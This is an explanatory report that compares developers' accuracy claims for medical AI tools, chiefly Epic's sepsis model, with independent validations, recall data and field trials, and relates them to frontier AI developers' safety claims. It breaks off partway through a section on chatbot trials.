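# What overpromised AI products in health, driving and hiring teach about trusting developers' safety claims

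## What developers claim and how a claim can be checked

Companies sell AI products that predict which hospital patients will become dangerously ill, steer cars and rank job applicants, and they market these products with claims about how well they work. Researchers, regulators and courts have since compared many of these claims with how the products perform in ordinary use. Their findings are relevant to a newer kind of claim. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish reports in which they judge their own systems safe enough to release, and most readers have to take those judgements largely on trust.

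A hospital tool that predicts sepsis shows most of the difficulties. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. The tool, sold by the large medical-records software vendor Epic Systems, recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company's documentation put its accuracy at 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then did an external validation, which tests a finished model on data from places or people that played no part in building it. They ran the tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63,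 as they reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

### Four kinds of claim

Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 is a measured score, the easiest kind of claim to check, because anyone with the tool and enough patient records can measure it again. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) call something directly measurable a criterion, and use "construct" for an abstract quality, such as trustworthiness, that no test measures directly. The wider the gap between what a company measured and what it asserts, the more evidence the assertion needs. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by four of the same researchers, reduces the check to asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A result too narrow for a grand claim can still support a modest one. For example,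 high accuracy in arithmetic is weak evidence that a model is intelligent but good evidence that it can serve as a calculator.

Comparing a tool with humans requires also measuring how people do on the same task with the same information. Stanford HAI cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams. That claim compares exam marks, so an employer who wants to know how the model compares with a graduate at work needs a different test. In the Michigan study, the relevant comparison was with the doctors already treating the patients. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the tool flagged only 183 to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. A tool can therefore do better than guessing and still add little to what staff already know.

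Names and slogans can imply an ability without giving a figure that anyone could re-measure, or credit a product with a result that may have had other causes. Epic (2019) ran the headline "Reducing Sepsis Mortality by One-Fifth with Epic" over a short account of Lee Health, a Florida hospital group where mortality had fallen by 20% since 2015. Lee Health's clinicians were also using a treatment protocol and a detailed checklist, and Epic offered no comparison group. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) dates the model's release to 2018, so some of the fall came before the tool unless Lee Health had an early version. Tesla implied an ability through a name alone when it called its driver-assistance system Autopilot, although the driver has to supervise it.

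Of the claims developers make, the judgement that a system is safe enough is the least directly tied to any single measurement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. To check Anthropic's judgement, a reader needs the test results, some idea of how low "very low" is, and a reason to think the tests would have caught a problem if there had been one.

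Anthropic's document is a long model card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, limits and risks. Long versions are called system cards. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a record of one or two pages. The people releasing a model would state its intended uses, the uses it is unfit for, the data used to evaluate it, and its performance for different groups of people. The cards were meant for readers including engineers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and individuals affected by its output. Frontier developers' cards keep the same basic purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for example, promises "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance.

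A safety case goes further, because its author has to argue that the results are good enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer typically writes it, an independent third party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator reads it before a major decision such as a release. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat even a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people as unacceptable. No practical number of test runs could measure a chance that small, so the case has to rely heavily on argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry in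 1965. They complain that AI developers mostly build the argument once a model exists, whereas engineers in older industries start it at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. OpenAI does not claim to have reached this standard. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star".

### What the scores measure

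Most of the numbers in this field come from simple counting. At Michigan, the sepsis tool raised an alert in 6,971 of the 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays and the tool missed 1,709 of them, so 843 alerts were correct and 6,128 were false. The sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value below follow from these counts, but the crash figures in the last row are invented.

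| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | At 0.63, the patient with sepsis gets the higher score in 63 of 100 random pairs |
| Sensitivity | The share of real cases that the tool flags | 843 of 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 33% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that the tool leaves alone | 29,775 of 35,903 stays without sepsis, or 83% |
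| Positive predictive value | The share of a tool's alarms that are correct | 843 of 6,971 alerts, or 12% |
| Incidence rate ratio | The event rate with a system divided by the rate in a comparison group | 2 injury crashes per million miles against 4 for human drivers, or 0.5 |

Vendors of medical tools usually quote AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is easy to misread. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later press release from the University of Michigan, says that the tool "could correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time". That figure is an AUROC, which measures how often the tool scores a patient with sepsis above a patient without it. A hurried reader would think the tool catches 87 of every 100 patients with sepsis. The share it catches, called sensitivity, depends on the score at which the hospital sets the alarm.

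Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. About 7% of the Michigan stays involved sepsis, and about one alarm in eight was right. On a ward where half the patients had sepsis, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in about two alarms out of three. An incidence rate ratio is useful only with a fair comparison group. A buyer learns little from a ratio of 0.5 if the automated cars drove on quiet suburban streets and the humans drove everywhere.

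### Three ways a claim can fail

Sometimes nobody has tested a claim, or only the company has. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's tool when Singh and colleagues published a paper saying that its ability to identify patients with sepsis still lacked an adequate evaluation. Epic had its own results from three sites. An untested claim may be true, but it lacks either substantiation, which is the evidence a company holds when it makes a claim, or an outside check on that evidence.

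In other cases, someone tests the claim and gets a lower result in the field. The fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 looks like a clear example.

A claim can also be true and fail to answer the buyer's question. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The company had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals want the warning before then. In the 2024 study of about 77,000 patients, the tool's AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 on data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the tool was partly picking up doctors' own suspicions from the record. A vendor could truthfully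 quote 0.87 to a hospital that needed early warnings, even though the tool would be close to chance for that purpose.

The Michigan result arose partly because the score performed worse in the field and partly because it measured the wrong thing. A buyer should check for these problems separately. Testing the score on new patients can reveal the first problem. Even repeated tests can miss the second if they all reuse the vendor's definitions, and only someone who reads those definitions will notice it.

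None of this shows whether a tool helps patients, which takes a different kind of test. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised study of a sepsis early-warning system in its emergency room and reported more days alive and out of hospital in the group that received early antibiotics. Yasir Tarabichi, a doctor who worked on the study, objected that tests of the score in isolation do not reflect how clinicians would use it. His objection is fair, but a good result in such a test would not show that the tool helps patients either.

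### How much of a claimed score survives

Comparing shortfalls between products calls for a common yardstick. Dividing 0.63 by 0.76 suggests that Epic's tool kept 83% of its claimed performance, but this flatters the tool, since a coin would score 0.5. Retained share removes the part that guessing would earn:

Retained share = (field AUROC − 0.5) ÷ (claimed AUROC − 0.5)

For the Michigan test, this gives 0.13 ÷ 0.26, or 50%, against the low end of Epic's range and 0.13 ÷ 0.33, or 39%, against the high end. The measure was devised for this reference, is not a standard statistic, and has several weaknesses.

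The retained share is affected by any difference in definitions between the two tests. If the vendor and the outside testers counted different patients as having sepsis, a retained share of 50% reflects both a real loss of accuracy and the difference in who was counted. The unit of scoring also matters. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's tool, and at Michigan it scored 0.82 when they counted each hospital stay once and 0.72 when they counted every prediction made during the stay. Against a claim of 0.83, the retained share is 97% or 67%, counting only the part of each score above the 0.5 expected by chance.

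A single figure also leaves out the variation between hospitals. Outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and the lowest result gives a retained share below zero. Small changes also affect the measure more when the claim is modest. A drop from 0.55 to 0.53 removes 40% of the claimed performance, while the same drop from 0.90 removes 5%.

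A tool with a high retained share can still be unpleasant to work with. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, after each had tuned it on its own past patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so the claim held up. Yet with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the alarms were false. Retained share can't be calculated for crash rates, slogans or judgements of safety, because they have no AUROC.

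### From single cases to a record

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. For example, 7% of the Michigan stays involved sepsis, so a doctor who knew nothing else about a new patient would start from a 7% chance of sepsis. Similarly, someone who cannot test a developer's new claim can start from how often earlier claims of that kind held up.

The rate depends on which past cases are counted, known as the reference class, and choosing that class takes judgement. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined outside tests of five Epic prediction tools and found that three performed below the range Epic had reported. A fourth, for which Epic had given no range, also scored lower than claimed, so the rate is three in five or four in five depending on whether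 that tool is counted. The rate could change again if the class included all hospital AI or all AI products. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. No past class fits the safety claims of frontier developers well.

Published cases can also give a distorted picture if they were not picked at random, which is called a selection effect. Suppose 20 of 100 products fall short of their claims, but researchers test only the ten that have drawn complaints and find eight failures. The published failure rate would be 80%, when the true rate is 20%. The published rate can also be too low, if companies with weak products keep outsiders from testing them.

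## Medical AI re-tested by outsiders

Outsiders can check Epic's claims about most of its prediction tools, because Epic states a score for them and the hospitals that buy them hold the patient records needed to test it. Patel and colleagues, mostly at the New York hospital group Northwell Health, searched three medical databases for outside tests of Epic's tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies that reported an AUROC, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. Where several studies had tested the same tool, they pooled the results into one average.

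### Six tools and their claimed scores

The table compares the outside results with Epic's figures. For the deterioration, end-of-life and intensive-care tools, Epic gave a separate score for each of three sites, and the claimed figure for each tool is an average of its three scores.

| What the tool predicts | Claimed AUROC | Field AUROC | Retained share | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
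| Deterioration (unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 97% | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 45% to 58% | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 87% | 5 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 67% | 3 |
| No-show (missed appointments) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 44% | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 98% | 1 |

The deterioration and intensive-care tools performed almost exactly as Epic said they would. The evidence is much stronger for the deterioration tool, which has seven studies with 15 separate results, while only the Mayo Clinic has published a test of the intensive-care tool. The deterioration results range from 0.63, among 500 COVID-19 patients, to 0.85 at one of the Yale New Haven hospitals. Epic's own interval of 0.75 to 0.84 gave buyers reason to expect some spread. A tool can perform as claimed and still give staff a great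 many false alarms. At a cut-off that caught half the deteriorating patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals, 6% of the alarms were right.

Patel and colleagues count the readmission tool among those that fell short because Epic's interval of 0.73 to 0.74 does not overlap with their own of 0.68 to 0.73, although the intervals as printed, to two decimal places, meet at 0.73. Their pooled data also include three unusual groups of patients: 467 people receiving antibiotics through a drip outside hospital, a group with cancer, and the inpatients of a Swiss hospital. Patel and colleagues flagged all three studies for possible bias. The other four results, from general inpatients at three Duke University hospitals and in Denver, average 0.73, the same as Epic's figure. Epic's claim seems to have been about right for ordinary US inpatients and too high for some special groups.

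The end-of-life tool fell short of Epic's 0.89, but the pooled figure probably exaggerates the gap. In one study, which followed a broad group of 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, the tool scored 0.82. In the other two, which covered 1,283 people with metastatic cancer and 871 hospital patients with cancer, it scored 0.73 and 0.71. Ranking a healthy 66-year-old against a frail 90-year-old is easy, but ranking two people with metastatic cancer is much harder, so any tool will tend to score lower in a cancer clinic. When results are this scattered, the pooling method gives small studies nearly the same weight as large ones, so the 2,154 cancer patients count for about twice as much as the 215,731 older adults. On the broad group alone, the retained share is 82%, and Epic's figure was still too high, but by 0.07 instead of 0.13.

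The no-show tool retained the smallest share of its claimed score, though the evidence is thin. A study of 92,457 outpatients found a score of 0.58, and another of 1,406 people with HIV found 0.65. Patel and colleagues give the pooled score as 0.62 in their summary but 0.61 in the body of the paper. Using 0.61 would lower the retained share to 41%, and using the larger study alone would lower it to 30%.

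A hospital should not expect a tool to match its average performance. For every tool with more than one study, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences between sites and studies, and the rest to chance. They also warn that weak results may go unpublished, in which case the averages overstate how well Epic's tools perform.

### Why version 1 of the sepsis model fell short

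None of the 11 results for version 1 of the sepsis model reaches an AUROC of 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. Two of the results come from the University of Michigan over overlapping periods, so some hospital stays are probably counted twice. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a more favourable test that is not among the 11. That test identified sepsis patients from diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83. Including it would raise the unweighted average only from 0.65 to 0.66.

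The omitted test suggests why the scores differed. Epic had built version 1 on billing codes, and an outside team that also used codes got a score at the top of Epic's range. Most other testers used clinical signs of sepsis and got much lower scores. Epic's choice to date sepsis from the moment a clinician acted also mattered. Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's account that this amounts to predicting the sepsis that clinicians recognise, when they recognise it. "However, we know that clinicians miss sepsis," Singh added. Epic's definition gave little or no weight to the patients whom staff would otherwise miss or reach late.

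Epic made the problem worse by including antibiotic orders among the model's inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's risk score. Researchers call this label leakage, because the data used to predict the answer already contains information about it. The score then looks accurate in a test on old records, but on the ward it reflects what the doctor already suspects.

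*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in the Michigan study that had found an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met those criteria. When the researchers counted only the predictions made before any of those orders, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. On these predictions, at the hospital's usual cut-off, the tool caught 20% of sepsis cases, and 5% of its alarms were correct.

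Epic's model may have done worse earlier in a stay partly because it had less data to use. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell at the earlier point, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting earlier may therefore account for about 0.09 of the drop in Epic's AUROC, while the remaining 0.06 suggests leakage. This division is rough because the two models differ in other ways. Even so, the basic model did about as well as Epic's product at both points.

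The third likely cause is that Epic developed the model on records from only three healthcare organisations. It gave every customer the same fixed formula. When researchers tested the model at nine other hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The two lowest scores, 0.54 and 0.56, came from the two hospitals where 12% of stays involved sepsis.

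### What the alarms meant on a ward

At Michigan, version 1 had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. If sepsis developed in 7% of 1,000 hospital stays, a tool with those rates would flag 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis and miss 47. It would also flag 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or 158 people, so 23 of the 181 alarms staff received would be correct.

Even the 23 cases overstate how much the tool helped, because doctors had already acted in most of them. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, only 7% of the sepsis patients, or five of the 70, were both flagged by the tool and late in getting antibiotics. Staff would therefore have to answer about 36 alarms to find each patient whose treatment was running late.

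Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the tool. It said their cut-off was low, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It also pointed out that the tool would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

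The last point is correct, and 183 patients is a significant number. They are the same patients as the five in every 1,000 above, but the total leaves out the alarms needed to find them. The argument about the cut-off is weaker. A higher cut-off would reduce the 158 false alarms, but the tool would then miss more than 47 patients. It also could not improve the AUROC, which covers every possible cut-off. Kamran and colleagues explain that a hospital committee had chosen the cut-off for the hospital's own alerts, from within the range Epic recommended. Siwicki reported in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the company's early-warning system led to faster antibiotics in the MetroHealth trial, but that result has no bearing on the AUROC either.

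### Version 2, a claim that held

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed much of this criticism. It adopted a clinical definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage, and replaced the fixed formula with a model that each hospital can retrain on data from its own past patients. The inputs still included the medicines a patient had received, so leakage remained possible.

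Wong and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the critical Michigan study, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at the four health systems where it matched Epic's claim of 0.83 to 0.86. The table gives their results with the alarm set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted, and its last two columns cover cases they did not count.

| Health system | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
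|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The least favourable comparison, Michigan's 0.82 against the top of Epic's range, still gives a retained share of 89%, and two of the four systems scored above that range. Leakage had also become a much smaller problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

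One weakness of this test is that clinicians saw the alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis, so an alert could have led to a patient being counted as having sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, which is reassuring. Dutta and colleagues provided stronger evidence by running version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 on two other definitions in official use.

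Dutta and colleagues give Epic's claim as 0.84 to 0.88, while Wong and colleagues give 0.83 to 0.86. The difference doesn't affect the verdict, but it arises because Epic keeps its model documentation behind a customer login. Outsiders therefore had to find out what the company was claiming before they could test it, and Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees as their source.

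Even where the model had a good AUROC, most of its alarms were false. AUROC is a poor guide to the share of alarms that are right, known as the positive predictive value. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, yet a smaller share of its alarms were right than in Oregon, which had a lower AUROC but more than three times the rate of sepsis. Epic had not hidden how many alarms were false. Its own tests, as Dutta and colleagues report them, found a positive predictive value of 14% to 20% at the same sensitivity, and Mass General Brigham got 20%. The figures are worse for staff who receive repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that a hospital would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

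The excluded cases are a more serious omission. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, because the scores are too erratic. Wong and colleagues followed that rule, so they had to exclude every patient who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases. At Michigan, an alarm set to catch 60% of the remaining cases would catch 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably already being treated, since the study's definition of sepsis required orders for cultures and antibiotics. But "60% sensitivity" does not mean the tool will catch six in ten of a hospital's sepsis patients.

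The AUROC also depends heavily on who is in the sample. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below patients who do. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The two health systems with the highest scores in the study by Wong and colleagues also had many short visits, with a typical stay of about five hours.

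This may explain why version 1, which had done so badly elsewhere, scored slightly above the top of Epic's original range at one site in the same study. Wong and colleagues ran it in the background on the same patients as version 2, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The earlier tests had mostly looked at patients admitted to hospital, while this one included everyone who came through the emergency department and left out some of the earliest cases. Version 2 still did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. But comparing that range with the 0.65 in the meta-analysis overstates the improvement, because part of the difference comes from an easier set of patients.

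These hospitals helped to build the models they tested by retraining them, so the studies were not strictly external validations. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 of its own earlier encounters. Epic claimed that version 1 would work elsewhere as a finished model, whereas its claim for version 2 is closer to saying that a method will work if the hospital supplies enough data and does the training. That is a reasonable thing to sell, but all four systems in the study had done both, so the study can't show what happens at a hospital that hasn't.

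Researchers at Tufts Medicine, another Boston group, did test the version without local training. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), they found an AUROC of 0.86 when they scored each of 31,951 stays once, which again supports Epic's claim. When they scored every prediction separately, it was 0.62. The first method gave six false alarms for every correct one, and the second gave 24. When the researchers also simulated muting repeat alerts for several hours, as hospitals often do to spare their staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alarm silences a later alert that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

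When the meta-analysis appeared in 2026, Epic defended its tools by pointing to version 2. A spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned first-generation models. The spokesperson cited the four-system study and said that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise tools locally. This is a fair defence of the current product, at least for sepsis, but it is less relevant to hospitals still using version 1. According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, nearly three years after version 2 came out, compared with 95 using version 2.

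### Radiology products

Epic is one company, and researchers may have picked its tools because they were already controversial. Surveying a whole market avoids that problem, though researchers usually have to ask a simpler question. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2023 on 173 AI products for reading medical images. All the products had the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. The researchers found at least one paper for 66% of the products, compared with 36% in a 2020 survey of 100 products.

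Much of that improvement comes from time on the market. Of the 85 products in both surveys, 81% had a paper by 2023, up from 39%. Only about half of the 88 newcomers had one, judging by the same figures. Products tend to reach hospitals before evidence about them is published, so a hospital that buys early often has only the vendor's own material to read. European regulators require clinical evidence before they certify a product, but the public cannot see it, so a product without a paper may have good evidence that buyers cannot check.

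A published paper is not necessarily an outside check. Antonissen and colleagues examined each study's authors, funding and declared interests, and classed 45% of the 421 newer papers as independent of the vendor, compared with 49% in the 2020 survey, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 16% of the newer papers followed patients forward in time, and most of the others used stored images. Most papers measured technical feasibility or diagnostic accuracy. For 31% of the products, up from 18% in 2020, at least one study tested whether the software changed a radiologist's judgement, a patient's treatment or health, or the costs.

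The survey counts papers but doesn't record whether their results matched vendors' promises. The nearest evidence comes from reviews that compare a model's accuracy on data from its developers' own institution with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC. A model that started at 0.90 and lost that much would have a retained share of 75% or less.

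Suleman and colleagues' own review found smaller losses. Only six studies of CT or MRI models met their criteria, and the median loss of AUROC was about 0.03. The four models with an AUROC for both the original and outside tests kept between 90% and 98% of their score above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Some losses appear in other measures, such as specificity. A model for detecting broken necks on CT scans kept its sensitivity when researchers tested it on older trauma patients, at 86% against 85%. But its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%, so it wrongly flagged 30% of the patients without a fracture instead of 6%.

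Six studies is a small number, and the review was not done carefully. For example, its summary lists a model for nose and throat scans under prostate cancer. The selection is also favourable, because it includes only models that had been tested on outside data. The team discarded 211 papers at the first stage for lacking such a test. Many of the models are research projects, so their starting scores are laboratory results rather than sales claims. Still, the two reviews support the view that performance normally drops on outside data, usually modestly but badly in a minority of cases. Epic's six tools appear to follow much the same pattern.

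### Recalls of authorised devices

In the US, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an AI medical device. Nearly all such devices go through a route called 510(k), in which the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not have to run a forward-looking test on patients. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%). Another 218 had no such study, and the documents were unclear about the remaining 180.

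Companies had recalled only 43 of the 903 devices, typically a little over a year after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study (17 recalls) and 2.6% for devices with one (13 recalls). This is limited evidence that untested products are more likely to go wrong, because the recalls were few and the groups differ in other ways. The kind of product matters a great deal, since companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of those that consist of software alone.

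Once Ren and colleagues allowed for such differences, the gap shrank. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study (range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (range 1.6% to 16.8%). These ranges largely overlap. The paper's headline finding concerns the 180 devices with unclear documents, which were recalled at an estimated 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study. The plausible range for that ratio, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues counted a link as evidence of higher risk whenever their model gave it a probability of at least 80%, which is a lenient standard.

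*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), found a firmer link. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found recalls for 60. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, with a range of 1.6 to 4.7. They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, which had the largest effect in the later study by Ren and colleagues. The later study also used a statistical method that pulls weak associations towards zero, to avoid reading too much into 43 recalls. Either difference could explain why the studies disagree. The evidence suggests that devices without clinical studies are recalled more often, but nobody has yet shown how much of the difference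 is due to the missing studies.

Even a firm link would be weak evidence of overclaiming, because a company may recall a device that overheats or confuses its users even if every published figure for its accuracy is correct. Of the 182 recall events Lee and colleagues counted, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, which might well contradict a company's claims. Another 44 involved delays or loss of function, and 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. In the later study, the problem reported for the most recalled devices was how people used them.

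Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault and reporting it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can find the faults. If so, a recall is partly a sign that a product is popular and its maker is paying attention. Poor accuracy is hard for any single user to see. If a company promises that its software finds 90% of fractures but it finds only 70%, the software can run as designed for years, and no one will have cause to recall it until a hospital counts the fractures it missed.

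## Trials with real users

A hospital can measure its software's accuracy by counting the fractures it misses on stored scans, but this doesn't show what radiologists do when the software flags something they had overlooked, or how many scans come out too blurred to read on a busy morning. A trial or field study includes the people who produce the image or describe the symptom, their equipment, and whoever reads the output and decides what to do. In a randomised trial, researchers also assign people by chance to use the tool or go without it, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the tool.

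### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, far too few to examine everyone. Nurses therefore photographed patients' retinas, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. Google had trained a model to grade the photographs on the spot.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the model with human graders on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme. The model caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the graders. But the test included only images clear enough to grade, which clinics cannot always get.

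In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist, sometimes even though the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed image uploads and held up the queue.

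Google had a good reason to make the model reject unclear images, since a guess from a blurred image could miss disease. But the 97% figure excludes rejected images. If the model accepts 79% of images and catches 97% of the cases in them, it catches about 77% of all cases by itself, assuming disease is equally common in accepted and rejected images. When the model rejects an image, finding any disease depends on whether the patient travels to a specialist.

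A later paper, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, was more favourable. It covers 7,651 patients whom Thai clinics screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The model returned results during the visit and was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, some only because the image was ungradable or their eyesight was poor. The two studies are compatible, because the model stayed accurate in clinics but the clinics struggled to supply usable images and to look after the patients whose images it could not grade.

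### Members of the public using chatbots

An ordinary person asking a chatbot whether to see a doctor has no nurse to help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this situation at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant got up to two of ten written medical scenarios. For each, they had to name possible conditions and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

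The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
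| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

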